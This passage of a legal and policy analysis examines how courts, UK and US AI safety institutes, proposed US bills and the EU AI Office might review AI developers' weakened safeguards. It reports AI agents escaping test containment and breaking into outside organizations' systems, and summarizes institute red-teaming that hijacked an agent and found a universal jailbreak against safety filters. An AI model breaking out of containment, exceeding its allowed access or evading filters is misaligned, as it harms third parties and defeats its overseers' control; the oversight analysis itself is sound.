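The parties are likely to dispute the word "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, whereas OpenAI says it learned of the attack afterwards. Both laws also limit who may sue. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can bring a civil claim under the computer crime law, and a private claim under the unfair competition law requires a loss of money or property. An advocacy group that met neither condition would struggle to sue.

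Someone injured by an AI system could also sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. The developer's safety framework could be useful evidence, since a company that dropped a safeguard it once considered necessary would have to explain to a jury why it did so. The plaintiff would still have to show that the old safeguard would have prevented the harm, which could be very hard.

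A developer could not win just by showing that its competitors were equally lax. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind reasonable practice. Courts traditionally give doctors more latitude, judging them largely by what other doctors do. AI developers might ask for the same treatment, but medicine has professional standards that doctors with no stake in the case can describe to a jury.

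### How judges learn the technology

A judge deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy would depend on expert witnesses. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. They can ask whether the expert's method has been tested and peer-reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether specialists accept it. The two Hugging Face suits are in California's courts, which have their own rule against speculative expert opinion.

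These tests apply to a developer's staff as well. An OpenAI engineer would get no deference and would have to explain how the substitute evaluations measured autonomy. The plaintiff's experts would face the same tests, and they may never have had access to the unreleased model. If nobody has a reliable way to measure autonomy, the side with the burden of proof loses, and that is usually the plaintiff.

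*Daubert* made judges stricter about expert evidence. Carol Krafka and colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed judges about their most recent civil trials with such evidence. The share who said they had excluded or limited some of it rose from 25% in 1991 to 41% in 1998. Stricter judges do not necessarily understand the science better. In a 2001 study of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, which is part of the *Daubert* test.

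Judges can also appoint their own experts, under Federal Rule of Evidence 706 or a similar California provision. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found in 1993 that only 20% of the federal judges who answered their survey had ever done so, and about half of those had done it just once. Many judges were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence, or realized too late that they needed help. Those who did appoint experts almost always reached a result consistent with the expert's advice. The power to decide can therefore pass to an expert whom nobody chose to make value judgments, as in the case about Duluth's drinking water.

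In the best-known example, Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of claims over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists in 1996 to review the evidence on whether implants caused diseases of the immune system. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not support a link. The panel gave many courts the same disinterested account of the science, but it took more than two years.

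A judge can appoint a special master to do part of the court's work, such as sorting through technical documents or supervising compliance with an order. Willging and colleagues found in a 2000 study that federal judges considered appointing a special master in only about three of every thousand civil cases.

The antitrust case against Microsoft suggests a more ambitious arrangement. The 2002 settlement set up a committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and had to give it access to source code and staff. A similar committee could examine a developer's internal tests and safeguards for years, but a court could normally impose one only after the developer had lost or settled.

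### The free-speech objection

A developer could argue that SB 53's justification clause violates the First Amendment because making a company publish its reasons compels it to speak. Two decisions from 2024 would support that argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled material such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In both cases, the judges thought the state was making companies express opinions on contested subjects.

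California could reply that courts are more lenient when a law makes a business disclose facts about its own products. Under *Zauderer* (1985), such a requirement is generally acceptable if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Securities law has long required public companies to explain significant changes in their results. A developer that explains why it changed its own safeguard does something similar, and the state does not dictate its reasons.

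This reply works better for some parts of a justification than for others. The number of employees who can access the model weights is a fact, but whether the added risk is acceptable is a contested opinion. A stricter standard of review would also strengthen the objection, because a state that penalizes companies for giving inadequate reasons has more influence over what they say. A legislature could avoid much of the problem by regulating the safeguard itself and treating the explanation as evidence of whether the company had acted reasonably.

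### Independence and delay

Unlike most other reviewers of AI companies, judges do not depend on developers for income, access or future work. They also publish reasons that others can criticize and later courts can use. But many cases settle before a ruling, and judges often seal confidential evidence, so the public may learn little about why a developer changed a safeguard.

Courts are also better placed than any voluntary reviewer to get information that only the developer has, although the developer may resist. The attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Once a lawsuit is under way, a judge can order a company to produce what it has withheld and punish it for refusing.

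The greatest weakness of court review is that it is slow. A federal civil case that goes to trial typically takes around three years, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, within five months of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Courts also will not decide whether OpenAI's reading of its framework was right unless the attorney general sues under SB 53 or the issue comes up in some other claim.

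A plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, which could stop a release before trial. In federal court, the plaintiff must show that they will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, usually before seeing the developer's internal evidence.

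## Government AI safety institutes in the UK and the US

Government AI safety institutes can test a model before its release, when a court would not yet have a case to hear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ specialists who can independently check many of a developer's technical claims. But both rely on developers for access, and neither is responsible for deciding whether a company had good reasons for weakening its safety framework.

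### Staff, money and access

Britain founded AISI in November 2023 as a research organization inside a government department. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In an April 2026 answer to Parliament, ministers said AISI's role was to build an evidence base on AI risks to inform the government's own decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

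The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and with recruiting well even though it pays less than industry.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. The department set up CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, without a dedicated statute, and renamed it in June 2025. Congress allotted up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, far less than the UK's AISI now receives.

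CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

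The public sees only part of this work. AISI publishes research and general findings, such as its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. That report drew on two years of testing, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). CAISI has published long assessments of Chinese models, but its observations about GPT-5.3-Codex, the OpenAI model at the center of the SB 53 dispute, reached the public through OpenAI's system card.

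### What a test can settle

If a developer says its model cannot carry out a long cyberattack, an institute can repeat the developer's test, give the model better tools or more time, or design a harder test. The institute does not have to accept the developer's result, so this is close to de novo review of a technical fact.

An institute with too little money can still get such a review wrong. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests can understate a model's cybersecurity risks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute that uses less computing power than the developer might get a more reassuring result for that reason alone.

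Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. Testers can show that a safeguard is breakable, but if they fail to break it, they have shown only that one team could not do so in the time available.

Two cases show how much testers can find when a developer cooperates. OpenAI described the first in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. They looked harmless at first because OpenAI had other defenses. But CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and could then take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

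AISI tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models without the usual refusals, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded to some of them by changing its software, its enforcement rules or the training of its filters.

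The second case concerns the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic said that the institutes had tested the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic gave them versions of its system with and without safeguards, internal documents and the filters' scores. Their findings included a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards against that class of attack instead of patching the one example.

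Both accounts come from the developers, which chose what to describe. They are still fairly good evidence that the institutes can find serious problems, since a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

The jailbreak also supports part of Anthropic's case for its insider footnote, since it shows that a universal jailbreak, which the company feared more than theft, was possible. But attacking the filters gave the institutes no evidence about theft. To check whether an employee could copy the weights, the institutes would have had to test Anthropic's internal systems and see who had access to them.

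### From testing models to judging reasons

Testing could have resolved at most part of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A longer series of tests might have established whether the model had long-range autonomy, but whether OpenAI's framework made the extra safeguards depend on that autonomy was a question about the framework's wording.

The institutes' agreements center on testing models, so a developer can rewrite its framework without triggering a review. A footnote about employees, for example, would not show up in any test because it doesn't change the model.

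AISI has some experience with written arguments through its researchers' work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) works through an argument that a model is incapable of serious cyber harm. The developer sets out how the harm could happen, chooses tasks that a model would have to be able to do to cause it, then shows that its model fails at them. A reviewer can challenge each step separately, for example by accepting the test results but objecting that the developer overlooked a way of causing harm.

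Anthropic's case for the footnote could take the same form. The company would have to state how many employees it had excluded, what each group could do with its access, and why thieves could not get in through an employee's account. A reviewer could then see which claims were supported by evidence. Besides people who test models, AISI would need people who understand corporate security and could question staff.

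An institute can also help judge a proposed replacement for a safeguard. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that the method was effective but might not last if someone trained the model further. A developer that cited data filtering as a reason to drop another safeguard would have to address that finding.

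### What the Commons committee found missing

*Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, is the most direct official account of what AISI cannot do. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including no statutory access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that AISI is not a regulator. It says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company safety assessments differ.

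According to Computer Weekly, an earlier committee was already concerned in 2024 by reports that AISI could not test some developers' models before release, despite the companies' promises at the Bletchley Park summit. Companies have cooperated more since then, but they could stop, and a developer might be especially tempted to do so if it expected a bad result.

An institute with a right to test models would still lack much of the relevant evidence. Anthropic's footnote concerned its own employees, and the disputed OpenAI safeguards concerned use of a model inside the company. An institute would need access to security records and staff to review either. The committee separately lists weak controls on training, containment and the use of models before release, so it evidently does not think testing finished products is enough.

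Verification can also fail after an outsider gains access. On November 30 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A company may have good security reasons for redacting a report, but an institute could at least read the full version and say whether the redactions changed its meaning.

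AISI has no power to stop a release, so it can only warn the company, ministers or the public. A warning may be enough when the developer wants to fix a flaw, as when OpenAI fixed one within a day. It is much less likely to work when the developer understands the objection and has decided to go ahead anyway, as a company that has just justified weakening a safeguard usually has.

The committee thinks government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It also lists the lack of defined risk thresholds as a gap. If Parliament gave AISI the power to stop releases without setting thresholds, the institute's technical staff would in effect have to set them, and they have no better claim than a developer's staff to make that choice for the public.

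Prime Minister Andy Burnham has accepted some of this. He told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively, and that they might work inside the companies. He was responding partly to a letter from AISI's directors, who warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If a developer drops a safeguard because it expects its monitoring to catch a misbehaving model, AISI may therefore be unable to confirm or refute that the monitoring would work. The outcome would then depend on who bears the burden of proof, and the directors' warning is a good reason to place it on the developer.

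British law might also have limited reach. Most of the companies building the leading models are based in the US or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledges. Britain could set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but it would have trouble forcing a Californian company to open its access logs.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

Congress has more power over the companies. As of December 4, 2026, its members had made three major proposals, none of which had become law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still enforce SB 53.

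They differ in how early the regulator gets involved and how much it could see:

| Proposal | Main backer or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

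The May 2025 change is a useful test of all three. Under the FRONTIER Act, a regulator might have had no grounds to intervene. Even Greenblatt saw no large immediate danger from Claude Opus 4, and a power to block dangerous models does not clearly cover a fairly safe model with a poorly explained safeguard. Without binding standards, the regulator would also have had to decide how much protection was enough.

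The MONITOR Act would have required Anthropic to get permission before releasing Opus 4, if the model counted as advanced. The regulator could have asked about the footnote before the release, and Anthropic would have had a strong reason to answer. But a review tied to releases could miss a company's decision to drop a safeguard six months later, or to drop one that protected only models in internal use.

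Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI draft, would have the best chance of noticing such a change. They might hear about it while staff were still debating it, and could see whether anyone mentioned the release date. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give companies a reason to keep a useful safeguard even if no evaluator objected. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

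All three would focus mainly on how dangerous a model is, rather than on how good the company's reasons are. A regulator concerned with public safety should care more about a dangerous change made for sincere and careful reasons than about a harmless change made for a bad one. It would still learn something from the bad reason, because a company that justifies small changes carelessly may do the same with large ones.

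Any of these regulators would be a federal agency, so a company it turned down could sue, and the court would probably apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The regulator would have a better claim to deference on its technical predictions than a developer would, because it would have authority from Congress and no stake in the release.

### An institute as the main reviewer

The two institutes have more practice testing frontier models than any other public body. They can handle confidential material, do not sell their services to developers, and can work in the weeks before a release. If a legislature wanted one main reviewer, building a new body would be wasteful while skilled people are so scarce.

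A law could end the institutes' dependence on voluntary access, but political direction would be harder to deal with. When CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the new terms reflected the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, but a government that wants its own companies to win might prefer a lenient review of their models. In a September 2025 assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI publicly criticized the security of its models and measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

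Secret standards would make political influence harder to detect. The White House has a voluntary pre-release review whose framework is known only to the participating companies, according to the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*. The defense think tank RUSI describes a related executive order that uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* links a later government directive about Anthropic's Fable 5 model partly to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. The directive came three days after the model's launch, so the government can act quickly, but outsiders who don't know its standards cannot tell whether it treats companies equally.

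AISI has its own accountability problems. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A body that could block a product would need a published standard, reasons for its decisions and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss.

Staff movement between government and developers is hard to avoid. The AI Security Institute advertises that its senior staff include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their experience is a large part of its value. But people who hope to return to the industry may hesitate to anger a future employer. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a 2026 House of Commons letter to the AI minister, the MP Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, once the prime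 minister's AI adviser, was taking a senior role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research funding agency. She asked whether some conflicts of interest are too serious for recusal to resolve. That seems true of someone reviewing a former or likely future employer. An institute could also require a waiting period before staff join a company they have reviewed, though it would then have to pay them enough to accept it.

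More access would also create risks. According to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), AISI was among the organizations that reported incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted beyond what their operators intended. An institute that receives unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, has to contain and protect them at least as well as the developer does.

Developers might also say less to an institute that could punish them. OpenAI gave AISI its safeguard prototypes knowing it would probably get back a list of things to fix. It might have shared less if AISI could have blocked its launch. US aviation regulators had this problem in the 1970s, when they wanted pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration, which could penalize them, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead and removing the names.

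That solution would not transfer easily to AI. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a report about an unreleased model would identify its developer even if it did not name the company. Developers also have much more to gain from hiding a problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead stations inspectors at power plants full-time, where they can look for themselves and so depend less on what the operator volunteers. It limits how long each inspector may stay at one plant to keep them from growing too close to its staff.

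A legislature could combine the two methods by giving an institute the legal right to test models and inspect records, and giving a separate regulator the power to block a release. Developers would still withhold some information because serious findings could reach the regulator. But the institute would no longer need a company's goodwill to see its next model.

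## The EU AI Office and the EU courts above it

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against companies making general-purpose AI models. It can demand a developer's internal documents, test its models and take them off the market. Many of these companies have also agreed to send it their reasons whenever they change their safety frameworks. A developer that objects to a Commission decision can go to the EU's courts, which then have to decide how far to trust the AI Office's technical judgment.

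### What a developer sends to the AI Office

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, sets out the details. The Commission has confirmed that a developer can show it complies with the Act by following the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

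The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter's text. Measure 1.3 requires a signatory that updates its framework to include "a changelog, describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Measure 1.4 requires the signatory to give the AI Office unredacted access to the new text within five business days of confirming it.

These duties are stricter than California's justification clause. They cover every update, so a developer can't avoid them by calling a change minor, and the reasons go to a body that can ask for the evidence behind them. The updated framework must also be "at least state-of-the-art", so a developer could not justify adopting one that had clearly fallen behind the best in the industry. That requirement might weaken, however, if standards fell across the whole industry.

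The AI Office may still learn of a change too late to do much about it. Suppose the Code had applied in May 2025 and Anthropic had confirmed its insider footnote on May 14, the day it took effect. The company could have waited until May 21 to send the new text, one day before it released Claude Opus 4. Measure 1.1 requires a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but that measure is about creating a framework, and a developer could argue that it doesn't cover updates. The Code's rule of interpretation favors applying the deadline to updates too, because signatories accept that its measures should serve the aim of reducing systemic risk.

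A signatory must also send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model goes on sale. Measure 7.2 requires "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The signatory must describe its safety margins, which must allow for flawed tests and failed safeguards. It must also give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold". Anthropic's May 2025 change log gave no such conditions.

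Measure 7.3 limits a developer's ability to select favorable evidence. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The developer must also name the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, including insiders, and explain how its security protections stop them. Anthropic could still have excluded some of its employees from the standard, but it would have had to defend the remaining risk in much more detail.

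The developer also writes the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to justify them, so the AI Office can object, but only after the developer has made the initial value judgment.

Developers that have not signed the Code must still obey the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, when its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code. It may also send them more requests for information and access to their models. For signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. A developer can sign only some chapters, but the European Commission's *General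 FAQ* says the developer then loses the benefit of the Code for the chapters it left out.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require a developer to hand over documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of a system designed to escalate, since the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information.

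The AI Office can next test the model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can use its own staff for the tests or appoint independent experts.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. An evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access might have been able to check whether such an engineer could copy Anthropic's weights. However, Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission search offices or question staff on the spot, which it can do in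 competition cases.

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require new safeguards if its tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act calls these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far above SB 53's cap. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a developer for giving it incomplete or misleading information, which makes it riskier to leave out an unfavorable test result.

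A full investigation could take a long time, but the implementing regulation also allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures. If there is a risk of serious damage and an initial review suggests that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission can block a release before opening formal proceedings.

The same regulation limits a developer's written reply to the Commission's preliminary findings to 50 pages. Annexes don't count if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. Limiting the argument but not the evidence should help prevent the information capture that Wagner described. The limit doesn't apply to a developer's earlier submissions, which may have more influence.

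The AI Office can begin an inquiry itself, and others can prompt one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for employees to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee who saw a developer weaken a safeguard for a bad reason could therefore tell the regulator directly.

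A panel of 60 independent scientists may also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, this requires a simple majority of the members, or 31 scientists. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. A poorly reasoned framework change would not justify an alert unless the panel could also identify such a risk, and the panel can assess only the developer's evidence that it has managed to see.

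### Forty safety staff

These powers are much stronger than those of the UK AI Security Institute, but the AI Office has fewer people to use them. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The British institute's technical staff is more than twice as large.

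The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in that unit. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they cited the British institute as the model for recruiting them, with higher pay, faster hiring and trips to California to approach candidates. They also worried that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier. Such an office would struggle to tell whether a developer's prediction was out of date.

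Outside experts can fill some of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9 million, in six lots. Five covered particular risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covered tools for testing AI agents. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel to carry out evaluations.

Many people with the right skills have worked with the companies they would judge. For example, the European Commission lists Marius Hobbhahn as a panel member. He runs Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, sometimes in collaboration with their developers. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but a contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban might leave too few experts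 to choose from.

The AI Office also prefers to talk to companies before it uses its powers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has relied mainly on technical "compliance dialogues" and expects these to intensify. The dialogues can fix a problem quickly, and a company may be franker in them. But they are usually private and leave out the company's critics, much like the early contacts between industry and EPA that Wagner and colleagues counted.

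### The questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI Office's first known inquiries are about containment rather than a weakened safety framework. They follow OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and another in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews reporting.

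The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. Five days later she said the requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

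The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organizations.

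The companies' best defense may be that the AI Act doesn't apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(8), in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. The Act's recital 25, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, extends this exclusion to research aimed at developing a product. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over them.

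The Commission has several possible replies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" and developers must assess systemic risk throughout that lifecycle. Developers could hardly do so if the Act did not apply to anything that happened before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies, but this exclusion seems to be aimed at planned trials rather than accidents.

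A narrower and seemingly more promising argument is that, even if the test itself was exempt, a company that puts the same model on the market must have assessed its risks properly. A breakout during testing is strong evidence about those risks. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption would be even harder to invoke if one of the models was already on the market at the time.

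Whether the Act covers internal use also matters for weakened safeguards, because some safeguards apply only to models that a company uses internally. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, even if no customer can use it. If so, the AI Office could examine OpenAI's decision to leave out safeguards for its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. But if the research exemption were read broadly enough to cover all internal work, the Office could not review many such decisions.

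### What the EU courts check

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. Companies normally start in its lower court, the General Court, and can appeal on points of law. The judges would decide for themselves what the research exemption means, because they do not defer to the Commission on legal questions.

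The EU courts review the Commission's complex economic or technical assessments only for "manifest error" and do not replace them with their own. In 2007 the General Court said that this limited review applied to technical questions as well as economic ones. The case was about whether Microsoft had to share information that would let rival software work with Windows.

In *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice explained how demanding limited review can be. In 2001 the Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drink cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission predicted that Tetra would use its power over cartons to dominate the bottling market too. The judges accepted that the Commission had some discretion, but said courts must still check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether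 it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion.

The Commission lost. Its case depended partly on a forecast that producers would switch to plastic bottles for products such as long-life milk. Only one of the three independent reports it cited dealt with that use, and that report predicted little growth. The Commission had also refused to consider Tetra's promises about its future conduct, much as NHTSA had failed to consider airbags. The Court thought a prediction needed especially careful support because the chain of cause and effect was uncertain. That is nearly the opposite of the reasoning in *Baltimore Gas*, where uncertainty at the frontier of science was a reason for more deference.

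This test could help or hurt a developer. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to restore protection against insiders, the company could argue that the Commission had no evidence that insiders posed a real threat. The judges would examine the Commission's evidence, but Anthropic could not win just by showing that its own prediction was also reasonable.

Recent rulings on digital regulation suggest that the EU courts review legal questions strictly but are fairly deferential on assessments of risk. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. In November the court rejected Amazon's challenge to the extra duties that EU law places on very large platforms, finding no manifest error in the legislature's view that online marketplaces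 with more than 45 million users could pose systemic risks.

In a third case, the fashion retailer Zalando argued that the Commission had overcounted its users by including people who never saw products from outside sellers. Zalando could not show which of its roughly 83 million users those were, so in September 2025 the General Court let the Commission count them all. A developer that could not say how many employees could access its model weights might be treated similarly. But Zalando's case took more than two years, and a developer could release several models in that time.

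The courts have more freedom over fines. Article 101(5) gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to its own view of the right amount. The judges would still review the technical finding that led to the fine only for manifest error.

### How deference can compound

The two layers of review can let through a change that neither reviewer would have approved by its own judgment. Suppose a developer wants to drop a safeguard, and everyone agrees that the chance of a serious theft must stay below 5% a year. The developer predicts 2%. The AI Office's analysts would say 8%, but they think a reasonable expert could choose anything between 2% and 15%, so they defer to the developer's figure.

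An opponent of the change then persuades a court to hear the case. The judges ask only whether the AI Office made a manifest error in finding the 2% risk estimate reasonable. They don't decide for themselves whether the estimate is correct or even reasonable. The office read the evidence and explained its decision, so they uphold it. The developer can now say that a regulator and a court both approved the change, although nobody outside the company ever found that the risk was below 5%, and the only public officials who made their own estimate put it above 5%.

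Judges defer to the Commission because they assume it has used its expertise to reach its own judgment, but here its AI Office merely passed on the developer's. If the Office's analysts had to record their own estimate of 8% before deciding, they would need to explain why the developer's 2% was better in order to accept it. The court would then have either a real judgment to defer to or an obvious gap in the reasoning to criticize.

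EU law already partly requires this. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty. The Commission refused because it believed European manufacturers made an equivalent. It had relied on a group of experts whose opinions it always followed because it had no other source of information about the equipment. Nothing showed that these experts knew enough about the chemistry, biology and geography for which the university needed the microscope, and the university had no chance to put its case to them.

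The Court of Justice struck the decision down. It reasoned that when an authority has discretion over technical questions, procedural safeguards become more important. The authority must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person affected, and give adequate reasons. The Court could see, without deciding whether the microscopes were equivalent, that the Commission had deferred to people who might not have been qualified to judge.

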